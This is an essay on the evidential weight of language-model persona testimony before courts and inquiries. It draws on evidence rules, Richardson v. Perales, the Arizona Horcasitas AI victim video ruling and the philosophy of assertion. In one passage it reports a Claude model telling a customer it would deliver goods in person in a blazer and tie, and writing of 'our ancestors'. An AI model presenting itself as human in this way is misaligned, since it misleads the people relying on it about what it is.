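# How much weight courts, committees and inquiries should give to testimony from language model personas

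## What role-play testimony is, and what evidence law asks of a witness

Role-play testimony is text that a language model writes in the voice of a character and that someone offers to a deciding body as a reason to believe something. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text and writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its persona is the character it has been instructed to speak as. The sponsor is the person or party who offers the output and answers for it. The deciding body may be a court, a parliamentary committee, a public inquiry or an agency that hears benefits claims.

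Role-play testimony has only begun to appear. At a sentencing in Arizona in 2025, the court watched an AI-made video in which the dead victim appeared to speak, and researchers at the United Nations University have built personas of people caught up in the war in Sudan. Survey researchers question hundreds of personas at a time instead of human respondents. Evidence law has no settled way to treat any of this, but it has old and fairly exact tests for eyewitnesses, experts and second-hand reports. Those tests are the natural place to start, even for bodies that do not have to apply them.

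### How a persona is made

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gives the basic account of how a language model generates text. The model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next, written P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). The system draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. A reply of a few hundred words takes several hundred draws.

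To make a language model play a character, a developer or sponsor puts a description of the character at the start of the text the model will continue, often with some sample dialogue. The model then produces a probable continuation, which is something such a person might say. It draws on training text that mixes fiction and reportage, and Shanahan and colleagues mention novels, screenplays, biographies, interview transcripts and newspaper articles. A model that speaks as a flood survivor may draw on survivors' interviews or on disaster novels, and a reader cannot tell which from the finished sentence.

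How closely a persona reflects any actual person depends on what else the sponsor supplies. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) describes two methods. In the simpler one, the model sees only the label of each question and an instruction to respond like a researcher hurrying through the survey. The answers are "plausible but ungrounded". In the fuller one, Anthropic's model Claude reads everything that a real respondent answered and writes a structured portrait of that person. A fresh session then answers the survey one question at a time, with access to the portrait and its own earlier answers. The portrait is its only information about the respondent. If the portrait omits that she rents her home, the model will fill the gap with something probable, and may answer as a homeowner.

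Because each token is a random draw, the same persona can answer the same question differently on two runs. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and sticks to it, whereas a model generates each yes or no to fit its earlier answers, with no object fixed in advance. If the guesser gives up and asks for the object, the model names one that fits. If the guesser regenerates that reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well.

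Many current models write out private reasoning before they reply, and could record an object there, a fix that Shanahan and colleagues foresaw. This works less well for a persona's whole life. A sponsor can write down the persona's age, street and job, but a curious questioner will soon ask about something the sponsor left out, and the model will go back to composing answers that merely fit what came before.

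A persona's answers can vary with chance and with the phrasing of the prompt. According to *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026), they vary systematically between prompts that mean the same thing, so a sponsor who innocently rewords the instruction may end up with a different witness. Researchers can make an answer repeatable by fixing the settings that turn probabilities into words, though another answer may have been almost as probable. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) fixed these settings when it put the same survey questions to two small open models with and without a description of the respondent, to isolate what the description adds. The study acknowledges that one fixed run doesn't measure how the answers would have varied across repeated runs or paraphrases.

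Human witnesses waver too, so a persona's consistency should be compared with that of a person asked the same question twice. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) makes this comparison using people who answered the same opinion questions ten days apart. Two answers drawn from one persona agreed less often than one person's two answers did. The usual ways of making personas less uniform are a higher sampling temperature (which lets the system pick less probable words more often), an instruction to avoid stereotypes, and an invented life story. With these methods, consistency on the open model Qwen was only 33–59% of the human level. Google's Gemma model gave more decided answers to begin with, so the size of the problem depends on the model. The questions concerned opinions on matters such as taxes and climate policy,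 so these figures are at best suggestive of how steadily a persona sticks to an account of a particular night.

### A flood inquiry, and five forms of model testimony

In an invented case, a river floods the low quarter of a town at night and people die. A public inquiry has to establish whether the warning siren sounded and advise whether the town should rebuild on the same ground. A housing charity has built a persona of a resident of the quarter from notes of thirty interviews and a folder of local press coverage, and it offers this persona to the inquiry. When counsel questions it, the persona answers that no siren sounded that night and that most residents oppose returning.

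The claim about the siren concerns one event. Somebody awake in the quarter could know about it, and the siren's maintenance log might settle it. The claim about what most residents want concerns opinion in a group, which no single resident, real or invented, is in a position to have observed. The usual evidence for it is a count of residents' views. A persona can make both claims in the same voice, one after the other, and a listener may not notice that they need quite different evidence.

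The charity's resident is a composite persona, meaning an invented individual who stands for a group. The charity could instead have given the model the letters and messages of a named woman who drowned, and had it speak as her. That would be a replica, a persona of one real person, living or dead. The two look much alike on a screen, but a replica can be wrong about a particular person, and that person's family or papers can contradict it. A composite doesn't depict a real person, so a critic can only object that it misrepresents the group, and showing that requires knowledge of the group.

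For the claim about returning, the charity might prefer a persona panel, in which it puts survey questions to many personas and reports the totals. In Bang and colleagues' version, the prompt gives each persona an age, sex, race and politics ("a 45-year-old White man ... a strong Republican"). With open models, the researchers read the probability that the model assigns to each permitted answer, draw one answer per persona from those probabilities, and add up the answers. They also adjust the distributions until the totals match tabulations from a separate sample of real people. This technique is legitimate, but it guarantees the match, so the match is no evidence that the panel was accurate before the adjustment. An inquiry that hears "62% of simulated residents oppose returning" would need to know whether anyone had adjusted the figure in this way, and what data they had adjusted it to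 match.

An expert persona is a model told to answer as a specialist, such as a hydrologist who can tell the inquiry whether the water rose too fast for any warning to have mattered. Much of what the model writes may be correct, because current models learn a great deal of hydrology in training, before anyone assigns them a persona. The instruction changes the model's voice, and perhaps which parts of its training it draws on, but the model still has no qualification in hydrology and has not visited the site.

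The remaining case is a model speaking as itself, with no character assigned, as when a committee member types a question to a chatbot. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that this is mostly still role-play. On their account, a model first learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant, which is what users then talk to. Their evidence includes models speaking as if they were human. A Claude model that ran a vending business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Another, explaining why humans crave sugar, wrote of "our ancestors". The three researchers, who work at Anthropic, are unsure how complete the account is, including whether anything with aims of its own lies behind the Assistant. A deciding body doesn't need to settle that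 question, because either way "I remember" carries no more assurance from a chatbot with no assigned character than from the charity's resident.

### Admissibility, weight and the likelihood ratio

Evidence is admissible if a body may consider it, and its weight is how much it should then change what the body believes. In an American jury trial, the judge decides admissibility under Rule 104 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, and the jury decides weight. The same rule lets the parties show the jury other evidence that bears on the weight or credibility of evidence the judge admits.

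The first threshold, relevance, is low. Evidence is relevant under Rule 401 if it has "any tendency to make a fact more or less probable" and the fact matters to the case. Rule 402 lets relevant evidence in unless the Constitution, a statute or another rule keeps it out. Rule 403, for example, allows a judge to exclude evidence when the danger of unfair prejudice or of misleading the jury substantially outweighs the evidence's value as proof.

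Rule 401 speaks of probability, and weight can have a number in the same terms. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a statement if the claim is true, divided by the probability of the same statement if the claim is false:

LR = P(statement | claim true) ÷ P(statement | claim false)

The odds on the claim after the statement are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. In a made-up example, a resident who was awake that night would report "no siren" 90 times in 100 if there was none and, because of the noise of the rain, 15 times in 100 if there was one. The ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.15 = 6. A chair who began at even odds should move to six to one that there was no siren, or about 86%.

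For the persona, suppose that the interview notes and press cuttings happen not to mention the siren, and that the model's training text ends before the flood. The model may still write "no siren sounded" in 70 runs out of 100, because failed warnings are common in disaster stories. It would write this just as often if the siren had sounded, so the ratio is 0.70 ÷ 0.70 = 1 and the chair's odds should not change. Under the test in Rule 401, the statement is not even relevant, however vivid it is. If the notes do mention the siren, the ratio can rise above 1, and all of that increase comes from the people who gave the interviews.

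### What courts ask of an eyewitness

Rule 602 allows a witness to testify to a matter only if there is enough evidence to support a finding that the witness has personal knowledge of it. The witness's own testimony can be enough, such as "I was at the upstairs window from midnight." This requirement is modest, but it limits what a witness may say. A real resident could testify that she heard no siren, but saying that no siren sounded goes a step further. She also has no personal knowledge of what most of her neighbours want, beyond what some of them have told her. The rule makes an exception for experts, who may give opinions on things they did not see.

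The law then tries to get the witness to do her best with what she knows. The drafting committee's notes to the hearsay rules, in the U.S. Code's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013), name an oath, the personal presence of whoever decides the facts, and cross-examination as the three conditions for ideal testimony. The committee says the oath to tell the truth is perhaps less effective than it once was, though Rule 603 still requires a form "designed to impress that duty on the witness's conscience". Presence is supposed to help because demeanour gives clues, and because lying may be harder in front of the person the lie will hurt. The committee describes the idea that cross-examination exposes errors as a "belief, or perhaps hope". It quotes the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore, who called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth", but adds that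 not everyone need agree with him.

The oath, appearing in person and cross-examination all depend on the witness being a person with something to lose. The charity's director can swear to how the charity made the persona, appear before the chair and answer hostile questions about the interview notes, but this would still not be testimony from someone who was at an upstairs window.

### Second-hand statements

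Suppose a shopkeeper tells the inquiry, "My brother said that no siren sounded," and the brother is not there. In a US federal court this is hearsay, which is a statement that someone makes outside the hearing and that a party offers there to prove what it asserts. The brother is the declarant, the person who made the statement. Rule 801 defines both terms, and its definition of a declarant begins with the words "the person".

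The brother's statement could be wrong in four ways, and the shopkeeper cannot help with any of them. He may have been asleep, or in a cellar where he couldn't hear a siren (perception). He may be confusing this flood with the one three years earlier (memory). He may have a reason to lie, such as a lawsuit against the council (sincerity). Or he may have meant only that he heard no second siren, and the qualifier was lost when he told his sister (wording, which lawyers call narration). The committee's note treats sincerity as an aspect of the other three, but many writers list it separately. The distinction is useful for a persona because a model has no lawsuit to win, but its sponsor may well have one. If the brother were in the witness box, counsel could ask where he was standing. The main argument for excluding hearsay is that counsel loses the chance to ask such questions.

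Whether a statement is hearsay depends on what a party uses it for. The committee's example is a car maker that cancelled a dealer's franchise and offered customers' letters of complaint to explain why. The letters mattered because customers had sent them, whether or not the complaints were fair. Similarly, the brother in the flood inquiry might have made his remark in an email to the council about a failed siren test, a week before the river rose. The remark would not be hearsay if the only issue was whether anybody had warned the council.

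Courts do not exclude all hearsay, and the committee says nobody proposes that they should. Much evidence from outside the courtroom is better than much that witnesses give on oath. When the choice is between second-best evidence and none, the committee calls it "clear folly" always to choose none. The common law bans hearsay in general but allows a long list of exceptions for circumstances that seem to guarantee some trustworthiness, and the federal rules keep this approach. The committee considered letting judges weigh each item of hearsay on its merits but rejected the idea, in part because it would make rulings hard to predict. A public inquiry more or less has to weigh evidence that way.

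### What courts ask of an expert

An expert need not have seen anything. In exchange, the court looks into how the expert knows. The U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023) allows testimony from a witness whose knowledge, skill, experience, training or education qualifies that witness as an expert, if the party offering it shows that four things are more likely than not:

1. The specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury to understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact.
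2. The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
3. It comes from reliable principles and methods.
4. The opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case at hand.

The Supreme Court had listed factors for judging the third of these in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). A judge may ask whether the theory or technique can be or has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether the scientific community generally accepts it. The Court said the list was neither complete nor decisive. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), it extended the judge's duty to screen out unreliable testimony to all experts, including engineers and tyre inspectors.

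The committee note of 2000 in the U.S. Code adds factors from later cases, and several seem to fit personas well. They include whether the opinion grew out of independent research or the expert developed it for the hearing, whether the gap between the data and the conclusion is too wide, and whether the field reaches reliable results on this sort of question. On the last point, the note quotes *Kumho*: general acceptance does not help if it is acceptance of the "principles of astrology or necromancy". The necromancy example is relevant to personas because sponsors can now offer replicas of the dead.

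The sponsor has to show that the expert's method is reliable, which is a lower standard than showing that the expert is right. According to the 2000 note, courts applying *Daubert* had excluded expert testimony only as an exception. The *Daubert* Court relied on cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful instructions to the jury to deal with "shaky but admissible evidence".

That phrase left room for dispute about where admissibility stops and weight begins. If an expert's data are thin, a judge might exclude the opinion, or admit it and leave the jury to discount it. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, recalls that many courts and litigants had treated the requirements of Rule 702 as matters of weight, which led to an amendment in 2023. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), by the committee's reporter, lists rejecting those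 lower-court rulings among the amendment's aims. The rule's text now states the sponsor's burden. (The same committee is still working on a draft Rule 707, for AI output that a party offers without an expert.) The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a handbook for judges, reads the amendment as also asking the judge to check that the expert does not overstate what the method can show. It also notes that some federal opinions advise against calling a witness an "expert" in court, because the word alone may sway a jury. A sponsor who has a model introduce itself as a hydrologist gets the same benefit without having shown any of the four things.

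The claim about returning to the quarter would normally come in as expert testimony. A pollster would explain how many residents her team reached, how it chose them, what it asked and how large the margin of error was. A persona panel offered for the same purpose is a method, so the *Daubert* questions apply to it with little change. They apply poorly to a single composite persona's statement about what most residents think, because there is no sample or error rate to examine.

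### Bodies that these rules do not bind

Much of the role-play testimony that people are likely to offer will be given outside court, where no judge can exclude it. Rule 101 limits the Federal Rules of Evidence to proceedings in United States courts, so they do not bind congressional committees. Elsewhere, the statutes that set up inquiries often let the person in charge decide how to handle evidence. Under an earlier version of Western Australia's *Public Sector Management Act 1994*, for example, a special inquirer decides according to "equity, good conscience and the substantial merits of the case" and "is not bound by the rules of evidence".

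The British rules are similar but shorter. Section 17 of the *Inquiries Act 2005* lets the chairman of a public inquiry decide its procedure, subject to the Act and to rules made under it. The chairman may take evidence on oath but doesn't have to. The sections on proceedings contain no ban on hearsay and no counterpart to Rule 702. Section 22 does carry over some limits from the civil courts, which protect people who hold information. Nobody has to hand over what a civil court could not compel, and public interest immunity still applies. These limits keep out some reliable evidence without screening for unreliable evidence.

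Section 17 requires the chairman to act fairly and to have regard to the need to avoid unnecessary cost, and these duties are in tension here. A sponsor could cite cost, since one persona is cheaper than thirty witnesses, while the council could cite fairness if the persona's evidence counts against it. Under section 21, the chairman may by notice require a person to attend and give evidence, to produce relevant documents, or to produce any other thing under that person's control "for inspection, examination or testing". He cannot summon the persona this way, but he could summon the charity's director and obtain the interview notes, the instruction to the model, the record of every run, and arguably the working system itself.

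For such bodies, the question is therefore nearly always how much weight to give the evidence. The fullest judicial treatment of that question for second-hand evidence is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Richardson v. Perales* (1971). Pedro Perales claimed disability benefits after hurting his back lifting something at work. His own doctor testified for him at the hearing. The evidence against him consisted of unsworn written reports by five doctors who had examined him but did not appear, and live testimony from a medical adviser who had read the reports but never examined him. One of the five doctors had described a "big physical healthy specimen" who was deliberately restricting his movements. Perales's lawyer objected that the reports were hearsay, but the hearing examiner admitted them and denied the claim.

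The Court readily accepted that the hearsay was admissible, because Congress had allowed the agency to receive evidence that a court would have to refuse. The judges disagreed about whether hearsay contradicted by live witnesses could be "substantial evidence", the statutory minimum for upholding the agency's finding. The Court of Appeals had held that it could not if the claimant objected and live medical testimony contradicted it. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three.

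The majority gave specific reasons for trusting these reports and did not rely on the informality of the hearing alone. Their authors were named, practising physicians with no visible stake in the result. Each had seen Perales in person, used accepted tests and written down the findings in detail. They came from five specialties, had worked independently and did not contradict one another. Perales could also have had any of them summoned for cross-examination, but had not asked. Under the holding, which depends on that last fact, a report of this kind may support a finding against a claimant who did not use the right to summon its author. The Court also mentioned the cost of bringing doctors to more than 20,000 hearings a year, but called this consideration "not controlling".

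An older decision was an obstacle because it stated that "mere uncorroborated hearsay or rumor does not constitute substantial evidence". The majority read this as excluding only hearsay with no rational power to prove anything. Justice Douglas, dissenting with Justices Black and Brennan, thought cross-examination of the doctors was essential in a case about physical injury. He would not have let the opinions of absent doctors defeat a man whose own doctor had come to testify. The disagreement was narrower than it looks, because both sides wanted somebody who had examined the claimant and could answer questions about what he had found. They differed over whether it was enough that Perales could have called him.

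The majority's reasons apply fairly directly to the flood inquiry. If the charity's notes name the thirty people it interviewed, and the chairman can call them, the notes begin to resemble the doctors' reports, because they are second-hand but come from identifiable people who were there and can explain themselves. An inquiry could reasonably base a finding about the siren on such notes. The persona's sentence about the siren has no such source. Its sponsor is identifiable and can answer for the method, but a chairman who wanted to ask what the witness heard that night would have to go back to the notes.

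## The case for giving it no weight

A persona of a flood survivor was not in the town when the river rose. It has no conscience for an oath to appeal to, nobody can prosecute it for perjury, and the drowned woman whose letters were used to create it said none of its words. On the strictest view of role-play testimony, these facts are enough to show that a deciding body should believe exactly what it would have believed if the persona had never spoken.

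Giving a statement no weight is different from disbelieving it. It means treating the likelihood ratio as 1, as with the persona's "no siren sounded". The view doesn't depend on personas usually being wrong, either. In its most careful form, it allows that a persona's words can carry information, but holds that all of this information came from somewhere else. Let M stand for the material the sponsor supplied, such as interview notes, letters or a script. The claim is then that

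P(statement | claim true, M) = P(statement | claim false, M)

A chairman who has read M can ignore the persona. This argument is weaker where the model draws on what it learned in training, which is not in M. That makes no difference to the question about the siren, because the training text ends before the flood, but it might help with the question of what people in flooded towns tend to want.

An Arizona appeals court has ruled on something close to role-play testimony, and its reasoning provides most of the legal support for the no-weight view.

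### *State v. Horcasitas*

In November 2021 Gabriel Horcasitas and Christopher Pelkey were in separate vehicles at the same red light. According to records described by The Copper Courier, Pelkey got out of his truck and walked toward Horcasitas's car, and Horcasitas shot him. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) gives the fullest account of the later proceedings. A first jury found Horcasitas guilty, but the verdicts were set aside because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone. A second jury convicted him of manslaughter.

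The sentencing took place in Phoenix on 1 May 2025. Martinson (2025), in *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements*, counted nearly 50 written statements on Pelkey's behalf and ten people who spoke. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, struggled to write her own statement and had the idea of letting her brother speak. She wrote a script for him, and her husband made the video, which the family played after the other speakers.

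OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him* (2025) quotes the video's opening disclosure, in which the figure called itself "a version of Chris Pelkey recreated through AI" that used his picture and voice profile. It thanked the people who had come. It told Horcasitas that in another life they could probably have been friends, and that it believed in forgiveness. It also told the court that the video was a true representation of who Pelkey was, unlike the way the courtroom had portrayed him. The video included some real footage of Pelkey. The legal news site Balls & Strikes reports that defence counsel had no notice of any of this.

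Judge Todd Lang said from the bench, "I loved that AI." He called it genuine and spoke of Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness of Mr. Horcasitas". PetaPixel's *Slain Man's AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025) quotes him at greater length. He told the family, who had demanded the maximum sentence, "you allowed Chris to speak from his heart as you saw it." The words "as you saw it" show that the judge knew he had heard the family's view. He then added that he had not heard Pelkey asking for the maximum.

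The prosecution had asked for nine years and the defence for seven. Lang imposed 10.5 years, the most he could give because the state had alleged no aggravating factors. Horcasitas's lawyers filed a notice of appeal the same day, according to the Arizona Court of Appeals docket in *State v. Horcasitas* (2026).

Lawyers who wrote about the hearing disagreed from the start. Above the Law (2025) wrote that "the courtroom should not be a séance". The victims' rights advocate Paul Cassell, in a post reprinted as Libertarian Guide's *Should a Killer's Victim Be Able to "Speak" at a Sentencing*, wrote that courts should generally allow such statements, within reasonable limits. Simple Justice's *Using AI, Judge Considers Dead Victim Impact (Update)* (2025) objected that the video created a falsehood by making the words seem to come from the victim's own mouth. Of the objections raised, this came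 closest to the eventual ruling.

### What the Court of Appeals decided

On 30 September 2026 a three-judge panel upheld the conviction but vacated the sentence and sent the case back for resentencing. Nobody had objected to the video at the hearing, so the panel reviewed only for fundamental error. An appellant must then show a mistake serious enough to undermine the fairness of the proceeding, and usually that it harmed him. The standard is meant to be hard to meet, since otherwise a lawyer could stay silent and save the objection for appeal. Horcasitas met it, which suggests that the panel did not see this as a close case.

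The state gave three reasons for calling the video reliable: it reflected what Wales believed her brother would have said, the two had been close, and the video was consistent with a statement that Pelkey himself had written and that his brother read to the court. A sister is a reasonable source on whether a man was forgiving, and his own writing is a better one, so these are reasons to believe Wales when she describes her brother. But they don't justify showing the court a video in which he appears to describe himself.

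The *Horcasitas* panel compared the video with photographs from *State v. Rose*, a 2013 Arizona Supreme Court case, that showed a murdered police officer's children at his grave. According to Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, the *Rose* court thought the photographs almost crossed the line into prejudice. The *Horcasitas* panel held that "the AI video crossed that line". The photographs captured a real moment, whereas the video showed thoughts "created from the imaginings of the victim's sister".

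The panel's central objection was that the video "erases the interpretive distance" between what a family believes a dead man would have said and what he did say. When a sister says "I think he would forgive you", listeners know that she is guessing and that she loved him. The judge's remarks show how easily a listener to the video can lose sight of that distance. He acknowledged it with "as you saw it", but he also spoke of Pelkey's forgiveness as an obvious fact.

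The panel wrote of the disclosure at the start of the video, "No disclaimer could cure that error." It was pointing to the figure's claim to be a true representation of Pelkey, so it may have meant only that this video contradicted its own label. On a broader reading, any lifelike figure that says "I" presents the words as the dead person's, and a label can't undo that. The disclosure, as quoted, covered the technology, the picture and the voice but left out who wrote the script. The state and the victims argued that nobody was misled because the video was clearly credited to the sister, as Mealey's reported in *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026). Brown (2026), in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair*, reads the holding as being about attribution, so disclosing that the video was artificial did not help.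 Experimenters have separately studied whether labels change what listeners believe.

The finding of prejudice is harder to follow. The figure in the video preached forgiveness, and the judge then imposed a sentence a year and a half longer than the prosecution had requested. If the figure's words had persuaded him, the video should have helped Horcasitas. The panel conceded that the record does not show precisely how the video affected the sentence, but held that "there is no question it played a role" and that the judge's reliance on it made the sentencing fundamentally unfair. One plausible explanation is that a gentle, forgiving victim makes the killing seem worse. If so, a judge can't correct for such a video by discounting its assertions, because its effect doesn't come from them.

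### How far the ruling reaches

The opinion is published, so it binds trial courts in Arizona unless the state's Supreme Court sets it aside. Courts elsewhere don't have to follow it, but they may find its reasoning persuasive. The panel noted that no earlier Arizona case had dealt with an AI depiction of a victim offered as victim impact evidence. It did not ban AI at sentencing, and it expressly allowed the real footage embedded in the same video.

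The panel also did not decide whether such a video could prove a disputed fact at trial. Arizona law does not treat victims who speak at sentencing as witnesses, so nobody cross-examines them. The same rule covered the relatives who spoke in person that morning, and the panel did not object to them. This is a problem for anyone who bases the no-weight view on the absence of cross-examination. The panel objected to misattribution and unreliability, which are narrower faults.

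The ruling's setting makes it more useful to inquiries and committees, because a sentencing judge is in much the same position as the chairman of a public inquiry. Both hear a wide range of material, have few rules for keeping any of it out, and must still be fair. Other courts have set a similar limit for ordinary video. In *State v. Graham* (2023), families showed tribute videos of two teenage girls killed by a drunk driver. The Alaska Supreme Court declined to set a bright-line rule. It listed factors for judges to weigh and said a video must not make the proceeding fundamentally unfair. Arizona's chief justice, Ann Timmer, declined to comment on Wales's video but described nearly the same limit in remarks collected by the AI Incident Database. She said victims may make emotional statements, but not to the point of depriving someone of a fair trial.

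The reasoning applies poorly to composite personas. The charity's invented flood resident does not represent any particular person, so listeners cannot confuse somebody else's guess with the "victim's own voice". A composite can still mislead, but a listener who forgets that it is invented makes a different mistake from the judge's.

Wales told Gault that she had meant to sway the judge and saw nothing wrong with that, because it is hard to convey a 37-year life in a two-hour hearing. She said that no jury saw the video, that the family made it only after the guilty verdict, and that the judge mentioned it once in about half an hour of remarks. Bot Mutiny notes that the excerpt of his remarks in the opinion refers to the video several times. She compared AI video to photography, which she said took about 15 years and five landmark cases to be accepted in American courts. She told KYMA that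 her goal had been to humanise her brother (*Arizona Court of Appeals orders resentencing in road-rage case*, 2026).

Wales accepts the ruling and is prepared to read the same words herself at the resentencing, before the same judge. "Chris's sentiment does not change," she told Gault. "The delivery method will." This should be permissible under the panel's reasoning, which shows how limited the no-weight holding is. The script deserves whatever weight a sister's belief about her brother deserves, and the video deserved no more, because once the judge knew what Wales believed, a likeness of her brother reciting it could not make the belief more likely to be true.

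### If a model had written the words

Wales said that she wrote every word and that AI supplied only the face and voice, so the video was not quite role-play testimony, in which a language model composes the statement. Suppose the family had given a model Pelkey's messages and asked it to address the court as him.

Most of the state's argument for reliability would then fail. The script would no longer come from a sister who believed he would say these particular things, and a model has no closeness to anyone. The state could still argue that the script was consistent with what Pelkey had written, and a court could check this by comparing the two texts. The problem of attribution would be the same, since a viewer would still see a dead man stating his own opinions. Wales's remedy of reading the script aloud herself would be less natural, though. Her own script expresses what she thinks, but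 she could read a model's only if she had come to agree with it, and she would then have little reason to use it instead of writing her own.

The sponsor can also run a model several times and choose which version to present. In a made-up example, a model that has read a man's messages writes a forgiving statement in 60 runs out of 100 if he would have forgiven his killer, and in 30 out of 100 if he would not. A forgiving statement from a single run has a likelihood ratio of 0.60 ÷ 0.30 = 2, so it is modest evidence that he would have forgiven. If the sponsor makes ten runs and presents a forgiving one, the evidence is much weaker. The probability of getting at least one forgiving statement is 1 − 0.4¹⁰, or about 99.99%, if he would have forgiven, and 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, if he would not, which reduces the ratio to about 1.03. A court therefore needs to know how many runs there were to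 judge how much the statement shows.

A model might do better than a sister in one respect, because its accuracy can be tested. Wales was grieving and wanted to move the judge, and nobody can measure how often she is right about her brother. A researcher could hide some of a man's letters from a model, ask it what he thought about the matters they discuss, and count its errors. The *Horcasitas* panel had no such test in front of it. A sponsor who produced a good one could answer the complaint about reliability, but not the one about attribution, and would do best to have a person report the result in the third person.

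### Whether testimony needs someone to vouch for it

A philosophical version of the no-weight view would apply even to an accurate persona. Richard Moran argues in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) and his book *The Exchange of Words* (2018) that being told something differs in kind from finding evidence of it. A footprint loses its value as evidence if a detective learns that someone planted it to make him believe something. But speakers always choose their words deliberately, in order to be believed, and make no secret of it. If words were evidence of the same kind as the footprint, this openness ought to make listeners more suspicious, and it normally doesn't.

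Moran argues that a speaker who tells you something gives you an assurance. When your neighbour tells you that no siren sounded, she takes responsibility for the truth of what she says, and you can hold it against her if she is wrong. You have reason to believe her because she has taken that responsibility. On this account, a court, committee or inquiry that treats a persona's sentence as testimony is relying on an assurance that nobody gave, even though the sentence is worded as if someone had.

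Recent philosophy of language asks whether an AI system can assert anything. In *AI Assertion* (2025), Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue that a system can do so only if its outputs have the function of describing the world and the people it deals with can sanction it. A model trained only to predict text fails the first condition. Further training for correctness may give its outputs a descriptive function, but on their account it still can't be sanctioned in the relevant sense. A persona seems less likely to qualify than an ordinary chatbot, because the instruction to play a part gives its outputs the function of staying in character, which they can do even when they are false.

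Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne are more generous in *Chatting with Bots* (2024). They take seriously both the case for chatbot assertion and the objections to it, and propose an intermediate category of "proto-assertion", drawing on how the ability to assert develops. Even if they are right, an inquiry would gain little, because a chairman wants somebody who will answer for a statement if it proves false, and a proto-asserter can't do that.

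The persona's sponsor can vouch for what it says, though. Butlin and Viebahn discuss the possibility that people use AI systems to make assertions by proxy, as a minister uses a press secretary. If the charity's director adopts the persona's sentence about the siren, she has vouched for it. But her assurance is worth no more than her grounds for it, which are the charity's interview notes and press cuttings.

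The assurance view has a well-known difficulty, which Jennifer Lackey presses in *Learning from Words* (2008). Someone who overhears a conversation through a wall receives no assurance, because nobody is addressing him, yet he seems to have as good a reason to believe what he hears as the person addressed. An assurance from a hopelessly unreliable speaker gives nobody a good reason to believe what the speaker says. Lackey concludes that testimony's connection with the truth makes it worth believing. This seems right for a deciding body. Oaths and penalties matter largely because they tend to make people more careful and honest, and so raise the likelihood ratio. They don't make a persona more reliable in this way, but something else could in principle.

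### Readings from instruments

An output does not lose all its weight just because there is no speaker behind it. If a gauge upstream of the town recorded the river at 4.1 metres at ten past one in the morning, the inquiry would rely on that reading even though a gauge cannot testify under oath. It would probably rely on it more than on any resident's memory of how high the water was.

In *Epistemic Extendedness, Testimony, and the Epistemology of Instrument-Based Belief* (2012), Sanford Goldberg accepts that people learn from devices such as clocks but distinguishes this from learning from other people. When a listener believes a speaker, a full assessment of the belief must include how well the speaker formed and reported her view. A clock is only a mechanism, so the assessment falls on the person who relied on it. In a public inquiry, this puts the burden on the chairman and on whoever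 asks him to trust the device.

The gauge can withstand that scrutiny because its float sat in the river, so the reading would have been different if the water had been lower. An engineer can also explain when she last calibrated it and how inaccurate it tends to be. The charity's persona had no comparable contact with the siren, so on this claim the comparison with instruments supports the no-weight view.

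Model testimony compares better as evidence of what residents want. Models learn from text in which real people express opinions, and researchers can compare a persona panel's totals with a survey of real people. Whether panels do well in such comparisons is an empirical question, and adopting a blanket rule of no weight would mean assuming the answer without testing it.

Treating a persona as an instrument limits what its sponsor can justify letting it say. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller, in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (2020), proposed the term "quasi-testimony" for what machines tell us, and listed ways in which it differs from human testimony. Machine output was not imaginative or playful, and it followed a script within a restricted context. That description fits a satnav, but a language model playing a flood survivor is imaginative by design and will talk about anything. An instrument's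 reading is also useful partly because it is presented only as a reading, with no claim to memory or fear, so a sponsor who defends a persona as a measuring device has no good reason to let it say "I remember the water coming under the door".

### Speaking for people who could speak, and for people who cannot

Some objections would remain even if a persona's testimony were accurate. Most residents of the low quarter survived and could come to the inquiry. If a charity sends a persona in their place, they may reasonably complain even if they agree with all of its testimony.

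Linda Alcoff's essay *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991) is the usual starting point for this complaint. One of her examples is Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author who wrote first-person accounts of the lives of Native Canadian women. At a book fair in Montreal in 1988, a group of Native Canadian writers asked Cameron to "move over", arguing that her books, whatever her intentions, disempowered Native authors. Alcoff draws on the claims that a speaker's social position affects what her words mean and how listeners take them, and that privileged people who speak for less privileged people often reinforce the disadvantage.

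A composite persona fits this pattern closely. The charity chose its words indirectly, a company elsewhere trained the model, and its "I" refers to nobody who lives in the quarter. A chairman who has questioned a fluent simulated resident may feel he has heard from the residents and call fewer of them. Personas of living refugees, such as those the United Nations University built, raise the same worry.

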